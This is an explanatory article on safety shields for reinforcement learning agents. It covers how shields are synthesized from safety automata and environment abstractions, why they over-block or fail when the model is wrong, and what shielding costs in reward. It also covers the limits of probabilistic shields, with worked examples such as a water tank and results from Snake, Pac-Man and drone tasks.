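# Safety shields in reinforcement learning that block too much or rely on a wrong model

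## How a shield is built and what its guarantees assume

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a component that restricts or replaces a learning agent's actions so that a stated safety requirement holds. It operates both while the agent learns by trial and error and after the agent is deployed. Shields have two known weaknesses, both of which come from how they are built. They can block harmless actions, which may lower the agent's reward and distort what it learns. They also rely on a simplified model of the agent's environment, and the safety guarantee can fail when that model is wrong.

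Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next after each action, and a function that assigns rewards. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes its expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps away weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At the start the agent does not know the transition probabilities and has to discover the consequences of its actions by trying them. Designers can penalize harmful actions, but the agent learns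 from a penalty only after it has done the harm.

Shields come from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small correcting circuit to a design too complex to verify, such as a traffic light controller that must never show green to two crossing roads. A circuit that held both lights at red would also meet that requirement, so the paper added a second one: the shield must change the output only when necessary and as little as possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) applied both requirements to learning agents.

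### From two automata to a list of allowed actions

Their running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way the agent does not know in advance. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

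The shield needs two inputs, and the first is the safety specification, a precise statement of what must never happen. Alshiekh and colleagues write it in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events in which G means "at every step" and X means "one step later". Half of the wear rule reads

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

which means that if the valve is open now and closed one step later, it is still closed two and three steps later. A requirement counts as a safety requirement in the technical sense if every violation of it shows up after finitely many steps. "The tank never overflows" passes this test. "The tank is full at some point" fails it, since no finite wait can refute it. A standard algorithm turns a safety formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the valve setting and the water level step by step and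 drops into an error state as soon as the formula fails. The tank's automaton has six ordinary states, which keep count of how long the valve has been open or closed.

The second input is the abstraction, a simplified model of the environment. It is also an automaton that reads valve settings and water levels, but it describes what the environment can do. For the tank, it has a hundred states, one per litre. The level can rise by 0 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and fall by at most 1 litre a second when it is closed. If the level changes in any other way, the abstraction enters its own error state, which means the environment has departed from the model.

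An abstraction can leave out much of the real MDP. The tank's abstraction, for example, omits heating and energy because neither affects overflow. The only requirement is that every sequence of events that can occur in the real MDP is also possible in the abstraction. The proofs still hold if the abstraction also includes any number of events that never happen in reality.

The abstraction also contains no probabilities. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the effect with a delivery drone flying among buildings in a side wind. From one cell of their map, the action "north" takes the drone north with probability p and into a building with probability 1 − p. When they turn the map into a game against the wind, both outcomes remain and the numbers disappear, so a one-in-a-million gust weighs as much as an even chance. This makes the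 shield strict: it blocks every action after which a violation might become unavoidable, however improbable the violation. (Probabilistic shields, which tolerate some stated level of risk, keep the numbers.)

An algorithm combines the two automata into a game between the agent and the environment. Each position in the game is a pair of states, one from each automaton. In every round, the environment picks the next observation and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if the specification automaton reaches its error state while the environment's behavior still fits the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues count 602 positions for the tank, made up of 6 × 100 pairs plus one position for "specification broken" and one for "model broken".

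An agent can reach a position where nothing has gone wrong yet but error is already unavoidable, like a car too close to a cliff to brake in time. The algorithm therefore looks for the winning region, the set of positions from which the agent can avoid error forever, whatever the environment does. It works backwards from a list of the error positions, adding any position from which, for every action open to the agent, some reply of the environment leads to a position already on the list. When a pass over the game adds nothing new, the positions not on the list make up the winning region. The amount of computation grows linearly with the size of the game graph.

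In the tank example, suppose the level is 98 and the valve has to stay open for one more second. The agent has no choice, and the environment can add 2 litres and fill the tank, so the backward search puts this position on the list. It also adds a level of 96 with two compulsory seconds left, because that position can lead to the first. Opening a closed valve at 94 can lead to 96 with two seconds left, so the shield must block "open" there. The position "94, valve closed" stays in the winning region because the agent can leave the valve shut. Opening at 93 is safe because the level rises at most to 95, 97 and then 99, after which the valve may close.

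This gives the rule that defines the shield. Write g for the current position, l for the latest observation, δ(g, l, a) for the position that follows action a, and W for the winning region. Then

allowed(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }.

A position belongs to W only if the agent can handle every possible response from the environment, so the shield allows an action only if all its modelled outcomes stay in W. For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. It also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. The level might well hold steady during those seconds, but the shield still blocks closing the valve because the abstraction also allows the level to fall.

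A shield is more permissive the more actions or policies it leaves unchanged, and this rule yields the most permissive strategy that wins the game. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the current textbook version, in which such a strategy disables an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. The shield can therefore block a harmless action because the model contains too little information to guarantee safety afterwards. The paper shows how much this depends on what the model tracks. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but will crash if it is moving fast, and a model that tracks only position cannot distinguish the two cases.

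### Before the agent or after it

The shield can sit at one of two points in the learning loop. The extended version of the paper (2017) describes both, while the conference version keeps only the second.

At each step, a preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. In effect, the agent learns in a smaller MDP without the unsafe actions. A post-posed shield checks the action after the agent has chosen it. If the action is safe, the shield passes it on; otherwise, it substitutes another action that keeps the game in the winning region. The basic construction fixes this substitute arbitrarily and in advance. In a less crude version, the agent submits a ranking of several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one, going outside the ranking only if every action in it is unsafe.

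The choice between a preemptive and a post-posed shield is largely practical. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) explains that a preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that can take a list of forbidden actions as input, whereas a post-posed shield works with any algorithm. A post-posed shield even works with an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy, because the agent needs no information about the shield. But it has to stay on after training, since the finished policy may still propose unsafe actions. Both kinds use the same winning region, so a post-posed shield would replace the same actions that a preemptive shield forbids.

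### What the two proofs establish

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of the construction. The first is correctness, which means that no run the agent, shield and environment can produce together violates the specification, and that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. The shield moves only between positions in the winning region, and by definition each of these offers at least one action that leads to another. The specification's error state lies outside the region unless the abstraction has already failed, so the specification can be violated only after the environment has done something the abstraction rules out.

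A shield exists only if the system starts in the winning region, the set of positions from which the environment cannot force a violation. If it doesn't, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement where possible.

The second property is minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only when it has to. To prove this, Alshiekh and colleagues take an action the shield has blocked and construct a different MDP in which every step the abstraction permits has a positive probability. This MDP is consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far. The shield blocked the action only because the environment player could afterwards force a violation using permitted steps, and finitely many steps are enough because the specification is a safety specification. In the constructed MDP, those steps occur with positive probability whatever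 the agent does from then on. A shield that allowed the action would therefore be unsafe in at least one environment that fits the abstraction, so the shield had to block it.

The argument establishes that the shield is the least restrictive one among those that are safe in *all* environments the abstraction permits. The agent acts in only one of these, so the argument does not show that a blocked action was dangerous there. If the abstraction is loose, the shield guards against many other environments and over-intervenes, blocking or replacing actions that would have been safe in the real one. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues say that one merit of shields is that they do not hinder safe actions, which is true if "safe" means safe according to the model, but can be badly false otherwise.

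### When the tank and its model disagree

Two variants of the tank show both weaknesses in numbers. They are not in the paper; they only apply simple arithmetic to its figures.

Suppose first that the pump always delivers exactly 1 litre a second. The abstraction is still valid, because its range of 1 to 2 includes the real rate. Three seconds with the valve open now add at most 3 litres. Opening it at 94, 95 or 96 would therefore take the level to 99 at most, which is safe, but the shield blocks all three. Both theorems still hold, but the agent loses part of the tank's range, which matters if the heater runs most cheaply with the tank nearly full.

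Now suppose the pump can deliver 3 litres a second. The shield permits opening at 93, as before. With no outflow, the level goes to 96, then 99, then 102, and the tank overflows. The abstraction leaves out something the real environment can do (a model mismatch), so the correctness proof no longer applies. In their survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) note that simplified models can make a system more conservative and, for complex applications, can be incorrect.

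In the second variant, the abstraction does not allow the jump from 93 to 96 in one second, so after the first second the game moves to the position for "model broken". Alshiekh and colleagues call this the paradise state, because the agent has won the game whatever happens next. This scoring makes sense because if departures from the model counted as losses, the environment player could win from any position by making an impossible move, such as going from half full to overflowing in one step, and the winning region would be empty. The agent therefore has to play correctly only in environments that conform to the abstraction.

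In the paradise state every action leads to a position that counts as won, so by the rule above the shield allows every action. It therefore stops restricting the agent as soon as the observations have proved the model wrong, and the construction has no way to restore the restrictions. With 96 litres in the tank and 3 more arriving each second, the shield lets the agent close the valve or leave it open. Later it lets the agent open the valve at 99 litres.

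The same problem affects automatic controller construction in general. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) observe that a system built to satisfy "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold" has no further obligations once an assumption fails. Their example is a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the controller may stop serving any planes and still meet its specification. They argue that a sensible system should keep satisfying its guarantees as well as it can when an assumption fails.

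A wrong model can go unnoticed. If the stronger pump runs while 1 litre a second is flowing out, the level rises by 2, which the abstraction permits, so the readings look normal until the outflow stops. The readings may also be wrong. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out in their 2025 article that a shield built to keep a vehicle out of any state labelled "collision" does not protect against a camera system that fails to recognise the obstacle.

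Much therefore depends on the abstraction, which somebody has to write. Pranger and Könighofer, whose software now automates most of the other steps, still describe the modelling as problem-dependent work that can take considerable effort. Alshiekh and colleagues had already written in their conclusion that the main downside of the approach is that "some approximate model of when which action is unsafe needs to be available". They consider this unavoidable wherever the allowed actions depend on the state of the environment, since those actions cannot be identified without a model.

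## Does a shield cost reward or slow learning?

A shield can reduce an agent's reward in two ways. It may block an action that the best policy needs, and then no amount of training can recover the lost reward. Or it may allow the best policy but make it harder to find.

### Why the cost is not inherent

Alshiekh and colleagues argue that any learning algorithm that provably converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield, because pairing each state of the environment with each state of the shield produces an ordinary MDP. This holds whether the shield is preemptive or post-posed.

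The argument holds only if the agent observes the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the water tank, the shield counts the seconds since the valve last changed, so an agent that sees only the water level can't tell why "open" sometimes opens the valve and sometimes does nothing. Observing the shield's state isn't needed if the shield's decisions depend only on the current state of the environment. A post-posed shield must also choose substitute actions by a fixed rule, because otherwise the MDP changes while the agent is learning it.

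Convergence alone does not tell us how good the final policy is. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, address that question for safety filters, close relatives of shields that work on the real environment's states instead of an abstraction. Let Ω\* be the largest set of states within which the agent can stay safe forever. The safe actions in state s are

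A_safe(s) = { a : every possible next state after a lies in Ω\* }.

This has the same form as the shield's rule in the water tank, except that Ω\* comes from the real environment and the winning region W comes from a model. Oh and colleagues call a filter φ perfect if it always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe.

Their theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that every training episode starts inside Ω\*, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. Under these assumptions, the agent stays safe throughout training, and the usual convergence results hold. Suppose training yields a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible with the filter on. If the same filter stays on after training, the policy's return is also within ε of the best any safe policy can achieve.

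The core of the proof fits in two equations. With the filter on, the best achievable value V of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s,a)) + γ E V(s′) ],

where r is the reward, E is the expected value and s′ is the state that follows the corrected action. As a runs through all actions, φ(s,a) runs through exactly the safe ones. The equation is therefore the same as

V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of [ r(s,a) + γ E V(s′) ],

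which defines the best value under the safety requirement. For γ below 1 it has only one solution, so the two values are equal. "Safe" here means a zero probability of ever violating the requirement. The theorem does not compare the agent with one that accepts a small risk for a larger reward.

Oh and colleagues tested filters on a simulated car with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. Both tasks take place inside a square wall. In Goal, the car drives to a target past four pillars, and in Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle. Each method had five training runs, with 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. One filter simulated up to 100 steps ahead to check that the car could still stop safely. With this filter, the car committed no violations in training on either task. The filtered car's final return matched that of an unfiltered agent on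 Goal and clearly exceeded it on Circle, where the filtered car also learned faster. Plausibly, an untrained car trying to drive fast on Circle wastes training steps by repeatedly hitting the wall, and the filter prevents this.

These results are encouraging, but they don't fully measure how much reward and training time an agent gives up for safety. The unfiltered agent's episode ended at its first violation, so it also had a strong incentive to be careful. The filters also relied on a separate safety policy trained for 2 million steps, twenty times the training budget for Goal, and the learning curves don't include those steps.

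### What a coarse model costs

An agent with a shield can converge to nothing better than the best policy the shield allows. An invented example shows how far that policy can fall short. A delivery robot stands at a junction. Straight ahead is a dry floor cell, and the route across it earns a total reward of 10. To the left is a wet cell, where the robot may slide down a stairwell whatever it does next. A detour avoids both cells and earns 6.

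Suppose the abstraction has one state, "corridor floor", for both cells. The robot can fall from the wet cell, so in the model it can fall from "corridor floor", whatever action it takes. That state is outside the winning region, so the shield blocks both "straight" and "left". The agent correctly learns that the detour is worth 6 and takes it, however long it trains. Because the robot never enters the dry cell, the training data don't show the missing 4 points, and its reward levels off just as it would if 6 were the maximum.

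Both results still hold. The shield interferes minimally in the sense the proof uses, because the dry cell would be dangerous in some other building that fits the abstraction. The theorem of Oh and colleagues does not apply, because this shield changes a safe action. If the designer splits "corridor floor" into dry and wet states, the shield allows "straight" and the agent can earn 10.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about two practical questions, whether designers can build a permissive enough shield and whether it will stay on after training. Building one is hard in large environments. Oh and colleagues note that the exact method for computing Ω\* does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, while their two tasks have 40 and 72 observation dimensions, so they had to approximate the perfect filter with neural networks. A filter that relied on the network's safety estimate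 alone let some violations through. The look-ahead filter avoided them because it could check against a state known to be safe, a stationary car.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) warn in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that when a shield is computed from a discrete model, the coarse abstractions used in complex environments can make it too restrictive for the agent to find its best policy. They instead computed risks while the agent was acting, and only for the situations just ahead. They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first or to cut off its rival. At each crossing, the shield estimates the lowest achievable probability of a collision in the near future for each corridor, and blocks the corridors where that probability is above a threshold.

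In this setup, agents whose shield blocked any corridor with a collision risk above 1% earned slightly less reward in training than an agent whose shield tolerated a risk of up to 50%. The strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk, which gave the rival time to finish first.

### Learning behind a shield

Even a shield with an exact model can affect what an agent learns in a limited time. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot on a 15×9 grid had to visit two coloured regions while another robot circled the centre, in a set order. The post-posed shield was built from a precise abstraction. Agents submitted either one action or a ranking of three, and some were penalised when the shield corrected them. Only the agent that ranked three actions and was not penalised found the optimal path.

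The shield cannot have blocked a useful safe action here, so the merged-cell problem does not explain the result. A penalty should not matter in the long run either, because the agent can avoid it by proposing only safe actions. The difference probably comes from how much the agents learned in the time they had. After a correction, an agent that ranked three actions could update its estimates for up to four actions, while one that submitted a single action typically updated two.

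Their other tasks gave more favourable results. On a 9×9 grid with bombs, a shielded agent reached the maximum reward, whereas an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions did not. A shielded car learning to drive around a block improved faster than an unshielded one and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end. In the water tank, both kinds of agent found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing performance.

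Another difficulty arises when actions are continuous, such as throttle settings. Many shields for such actions use projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If any throttle up to 1 is safe, proposals of 1.2, 2 and 5 all become 1 and lead to the same next state and the same return. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

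Many algorithms for continuous actions train a critic, which estimates the return of each action, and an actor, which shifts its proposals in the direction the critic rates higher. Suppose the best throttle is 0.8 and the actor proposes 2. Because of aliasing, proposals of 1.9 and 2.1 earn exactly the same as 2, so even with an accurate critic, the actor gets no signal to lower its proposal.

Designers can treat the correction as part of the environment or as part of the policy. In the first case, the critic rates the raw proposals and has to learn from data that those corrected to the same action earn the same. Until it does, errors in its estimates may by chance push the actor back towards safe actions. In the second case, the learning algorithm calculates how the corrected action changes with the proposal. For the throttle, the corrected action is min(u, 1), whose derivative is 0 for every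 u above 1, so the actor gets no gradient there, however accurate the critic is. With several action dimensions, the gradient vanishes only in directions perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same optimal value. For some algorithms with randomized policies, even the individual learning updates are identical. The designs differ for deterministic policies, which the team tested with the algorithm TD3 on four simulated tasks, using seven training runs each. They also tried three remedies, all based on the squared distance between the proposed and the corrected action:

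- A reward penalty subtracts this distance, times a chosen weight, from the reward.
- A per-sample loss adds it directly to the quantity the actor minimizes. This can move proposals to the edge of the safe set but no further.
- A penalty critic, which the paper introduces, estimates the total of all future penalties and can move proposals into the interior.

The table gives average returns after training, and values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the return from the best of four weights, which somewhat overstates how well the remedies work.

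| Task | Environment: no remedy | Environment: reward penalty | Policy: no remedy | Policy: per-sample loss | Policy: penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, correction inside the policy did much worse on every task except the pendulum. With a remedy, it often did better, though it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Returns varied widely between runs, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence that one approach is better.

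Penalties can also do harm. On the pendulum, the largest penalty weight reduced the return from −11.5 to −45.5. In the navigation task, with the randomized algorithm A2C, the largest weight reduced the return from −19.5 to −56.1, and the average number of corrections rose from 57 to 100. The best route in that task runs close to obstacles, so the penalty is hard to balance against the reward.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, compared projection with masking, which is what a preemptive shield does, and with replacement, which substitutes a safe action that need not be the nearest one. Replacement performed best on the pendulum and quadrotor tasks, and a penalty for each correction improved training. Masking avoids aliasing because the agent never proposes an unsafe action, but it needs a description of the safe set that the learning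 algorithm can use.

### Removing the shield after training

The theorem of Oh and colleagues covers only agents that keep their filter. In their Snake experiments, Könighofer and colleagues tested what happens when the shield is removed after training. They trained agents for 270,000 steps with and without shields. Some of the shields were "informed", which means the agent received a reward of −100 for every action the shield blocked. All the shielded agents earned more than the unshielded one during training. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one. The table shows the wins of an agent whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its rival.

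| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 |

When run without a shield, agents that had trained with one won fewer games and collided more often. They had rarely collided during training, so they had not learned to avoid collisions. With the 1% threshold, telling the agent about blocked actions (the informed shield) recovered 78 of the 172 lost wins. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the rest are hard to recover because the agent is penalized for an action that might lead to a crash several moves later, and that connection is harder to learn.

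With a shield on, all four agents performed about equally well, including the one trained without it. So in this game, using the shield in training mostly protected the agents while they learned and did little to improve the final policy.

A shield may still be worth removing after training, because running it takes time and communication. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, study teams of robots that share a space. Their filter needs every robot's position and proposed action, and for twenty robots it takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available. A trained policy needs 0.6 milliseconds per robot and no communication. But when they trained three robots among four obstacles with a standard actor-critic algorithm and then removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes.

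They identify two causes. Because of action aliasing, the critic overrates unsafe proposals that the filter had corrected. The filter also keeps robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of how to escape one. Their method addresses the first problem by learning values only from the actions the robots carried out. For the second, it generates artificial near-collision states, computes what the filter would do there, and trains the policy to imitate the filter's response. Because these states are artificial, no robot has to enter them during training.

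The imitation step contributes most of the safety. Learning from executed actions alone reduced collisions from 98% to 8% of episodes, and every version with imitation had none. When the team ran the same policies with sixteen robots, the ones trained without imitation had collisions in every episode, while the full method had them in 7%. Imitation alone lowered that to 2%, but fewer robots reached their goals (93%, compared with nearly 100% for the full method).

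In tests under the training conditions, policies that used only local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. Policies that saw the whole scene collided in 7 to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound for robots that control their velocity directly. The filter limits how fast a robot may approach an obstacle. If h is the robot's distance from the safety margin around the obstacle, h may shrink at a rate of at most αh, where α is a constant. If the policy run without the filter never exceeds this limit by more than ν, the robot can enter the margin by at most ν/α, so it cannot collide as long as ν is less than α times the margin's width.

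To convert the training error into a collision probability, the proof also assumes that the imitation states cover the situations the robots meet later. For robots that control their acceleration, as in the sixteen-robot tests, the error term can take up most of the margin, so the evidence for safety comes from measurements instead. In randomly arranged scenes, policies trained with three such robots produced no collisions in teams of up to eight, but teams of twenty had collisions in 3.3% of episodes.

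## Can a shield allow some risk and still guarantee safety?

Even when the shield's model is correct, including its probabilities, a strict shield can be far too cautious because it blocks any action that has a chance of causing harm, however small. In many environments a strict shield can't exist, because no policy is free of risk. A self-driving taxi, for example, can't rule out every collision with other cars. Its designer might still accept a small collision probability, such as 0.5%, and would then want a shield that enforces this limit.

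### Comparing each action with the safest one

The taxi example comes from Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, who proposed a shield that tolerates some risk. For each action a, their method computes v(a), the probability of a violation if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible. Let v_min be the lowest of these values in the current state. The δ-shield allows a if

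δ · v(a) ≤ v_min,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. If the safest action carries a risk of 0.02 and δ is 0.5, the shield allows any action with a risk of up to 0.04. In a state where even the safest action has a risk of 0.3, it allows risks of up to 0.6. A fixed cap of 0.05 would block every action in that state, whereas the relative rule always leaves the agent at least one.

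Jansen and colleagues tested the δ-shield on Pac-Man, a game in which the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They learned from observation how the ghosts tend to move, then computed risks over the next ten steps. The agent earned 10 points for each dot and lost 1 for each step. An episode ended when the agent cleared the maze, which earned it 500 points, or when a ghost caught it, which lost it 500. The table shows averages over 300 training episodes.

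| Maze | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7, 1 ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6, 2 ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10, 3 ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25, 4 ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

In a second task, a forklift had to deliver packages in a warehouse without hitting other vehicles, and the shield operated only at the crossings nearest the exit. The forklift averaged −186 points and completed 16% of episodes with no shield. Shielding two crossings raised these figures to −28 points and 31%, and shielding eight raised them to 420 points and 71%.

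The shield helped these agents during training, but it did not keep the risk below any stated limit. Every Pac-Man episode ends in a win or a capture, so the ghosts caught the shielded agent in 16% of episodes even in the smallest maze, and in nearly all episodes in the largest. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to stop three or four ghosts from encircling the agent.

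When the agent gets stuck, the shield lowers δ a little to permit more actions, then restores the old value once the agent makes progress again.

### How tolerable risks add up

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) identifies two defects in the δ-shield. One of its examples has three stages and a risk limit of 0.2. At each of the first two stages, the agent can act carefully with no risk or hastily with a 10% chance of a crash. The third stage carries a 10% risk whatever the agent does.

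At the first stage, v(careful) is 0.1 and v(hasty) is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. With δ = 0.5 the shield allows both, since 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.1. The second stage has the same numbers, so the shield again allows both. But an agent that is hasty twice crashes with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is over the limit. With ten optional risks instead of two, the crash probability would be 69%. This happens because each v(a) is calculated on the assumption that the agent is careful from then on, which the shield does not enforce.

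Jansen and colleagues warned that a sequence of bad choices could still make a violation likely. They considered a rule that assumes the worst about later choices, but noted that it could become too restrictive or leave the agent with no allowed action. Newer shields involve the same compromise. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues cap the risk over a fixed number of future steps and ignore the risk the agent has already run, to keep the computation manageable. They acknowledge that the agent may reach a state where the cap no longer holds.

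The other defect appears when some action is free of risk. Then v_min is 0, the rule becomes δ · v(a) ≤ 0, and only risk-free actions pass, whatever positive value δ has. So wherever a strict shield is possible, the δ-shield is just as strict. Heck and colleagues observed this in all four of their test environments. An additive version avoids this defect by limiting the difference between an action's risk and v_min rather than their ratio, but it still lets risks add up.

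### Why no shield can give both guarantees

A shield with memory would fix the three-stage example, because it could allow a hasty action at the second stage only if the agent had been careful at the first. But Heck and colleagues prove that memory is not enough in general.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved two properties of the strict shield, correctness and minimal interference. With a risk limit, the corresponding properties are:

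- **Safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, its behaviour after the shield's corrections stays within the limit.
- **Permissiveness:** the shield never changes a policy that is already within the limit.

The strict shield has both properties when the limit is 0. For each limit strictly between 0 and 1, the theorem gives an MDP in which no shield has both. It covers any shield that takes the history, including the agent's earlier choices, and the agent's proposed choice, and returns the choice to carry out. If the agent chooses at random, the shield receives the probabilities.

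The counterexample has five states: a start, a left junction, a right junction, a harmless end and a bad end. A fair coin sends the agent from the start to one of the junctions. At each junction, the agent can take a harmless action or a harmful one that always leads to the bad end. The risk limit is 0.5.

Suppose a shield has the permissiveness property. A policy that takes the harmful action at only one junction, left or right, reaches the bad end half the time. This is within the limit, so the shield must allow the harmful action at that junction. If a policy takes the harmful action at both junctions, then whichever way the coin lands, the shield receives the same history and proposed action as it would from the policy that is harmful only on that side, so it must respond in the same way. The shield therefore never intervenes, and the agent reaches the bad end with probability 1.

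The same argument works for any limit ν between 0 and 1. Suppose the first step leads to each junction with a small probability x, directly to the bad end with probability ν − x, and otherwise to the harmless end. One harmful choice then makes the total risk exactly ν, and two make it ν + x. If ν = 0.1 and x = 0.05, these totals are 0.1 and 0.15.

If the risk limit is 0, a single harmful branch makes a policy unsafe, so the shield can judge an action by the branch it is in. When the limit is positive, the right decision in one branch depends on what the agent would have done in the other, which the shield never observes.

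### Shields that settle for less

A shield can keep one of the two guarantees if it assumes something about the branches it does not observe. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible there. It adds up the extra risk from each choice, weighted by the probability of reaching it, and intervenes when the total would exceed an allowance, which is the risk limit minus the lowest achievable risk. In the three-stage example, the allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first hasty action uses 0.09, and a second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks the second. In the five-state example, the allowance is 0.5 and a harmful action at either junction adds exactly 0.5, so the shield allows both. The optimistic shield never changes a safe policy, but it can allow an unsafe one.

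The pessimistic shield instead assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible in every other branch. It allows risky choices only after the agent's careful choices have brought this worst case within the limit. In the three-stage example, a careful first action lowers the worst case from 0.271 to 0.19, so the agent may then be hasty. In the five-state example, the shield blocks both harmful actions. The pessimistic shield always stays within the limit, but in the experiments it allowed almost exactly as little as the strict shield.

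Heck and colleagues therefore define saturated shields, which stay within the risk limit but would exceed it if they allowed any other policy. The five-state example has many such shields. One allows the harmful action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. Others allow it with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, for a total risk of 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Each shield blocks some safe policies, and someone has to choose among them.

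Their algorithm uses a log of situations and proposed choices to decide what the shield should allow. It starts with a strict shield and goes through the log one entry at a time. For each entry, it computes how risky the most dangerous allowed policy would be if the shield also allowed that choice, and adds the choice only if this risk is within the limit. The order matters because allowing an early choice can leave too little room under the limit for a more useful later one. An online version collects the log while the agent runs under the shield, and updates the shield between episodes.

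Updating the shield during an episode would break the guarantee, even if every version of the shield were safe. In the five-state example, suppose each episode starts with the strict shield. If the coin lands left, the agent proposes the harmful action, and the algorithm allows it because the total risk stays at 0.5. The same happens if the coin lands right, so every episode ends in harm. When updates come between episodes, the agent has to wait for the next episode to use a newly allowed choice, and a shield that already allows the harmful action on the left blocks it on the right. For the same reason, loosening a shield whenever progress stalls during an episode could push the overall risk past the limit, even with safe shields in place of the δ-shield.

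### What the shields allowed in tests

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, two drone delivery tasks, and a power management task in which the agent tries to serve as many requests as possible before the battery runs out. Each task had a greedy agent that maximized reward without regard to safety, a timid agent that had learned to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. The table covers some of the greedy agents. Each entry gives the share of actions the shield allowed, with the probability of a violation in brackets.

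| Task and limit | Risk with no shield | Strict | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline (from a log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 2% (0%) | 2% (0%) | 20% (10%) | 20% (10%) |
| Corridor, 20% | 12.5% | 2% (0%) | 74% (12.5%) | 94% (12.5%) | 97% (12.5%) |
| Small drone task, 5% | 24% | 21% (0%) | 21% (0.1%) | 25% (4.9%) | 26% (5%) |
| Small drone task, 20% | 24% | 21% (0%) | about 100% (24%) | 54% (16%) | 66% (20%) |
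| Large drone task, 20% | 91% | 16% (0%) | 92% (13.9%) | 73% (19.7%) | 74% (20%) |

The results from the corridor with a 20% limit support the complaint about strict shields. The greedy agent stayed within the limit without a shield, yet the strict shield blocked 98% of its actions.

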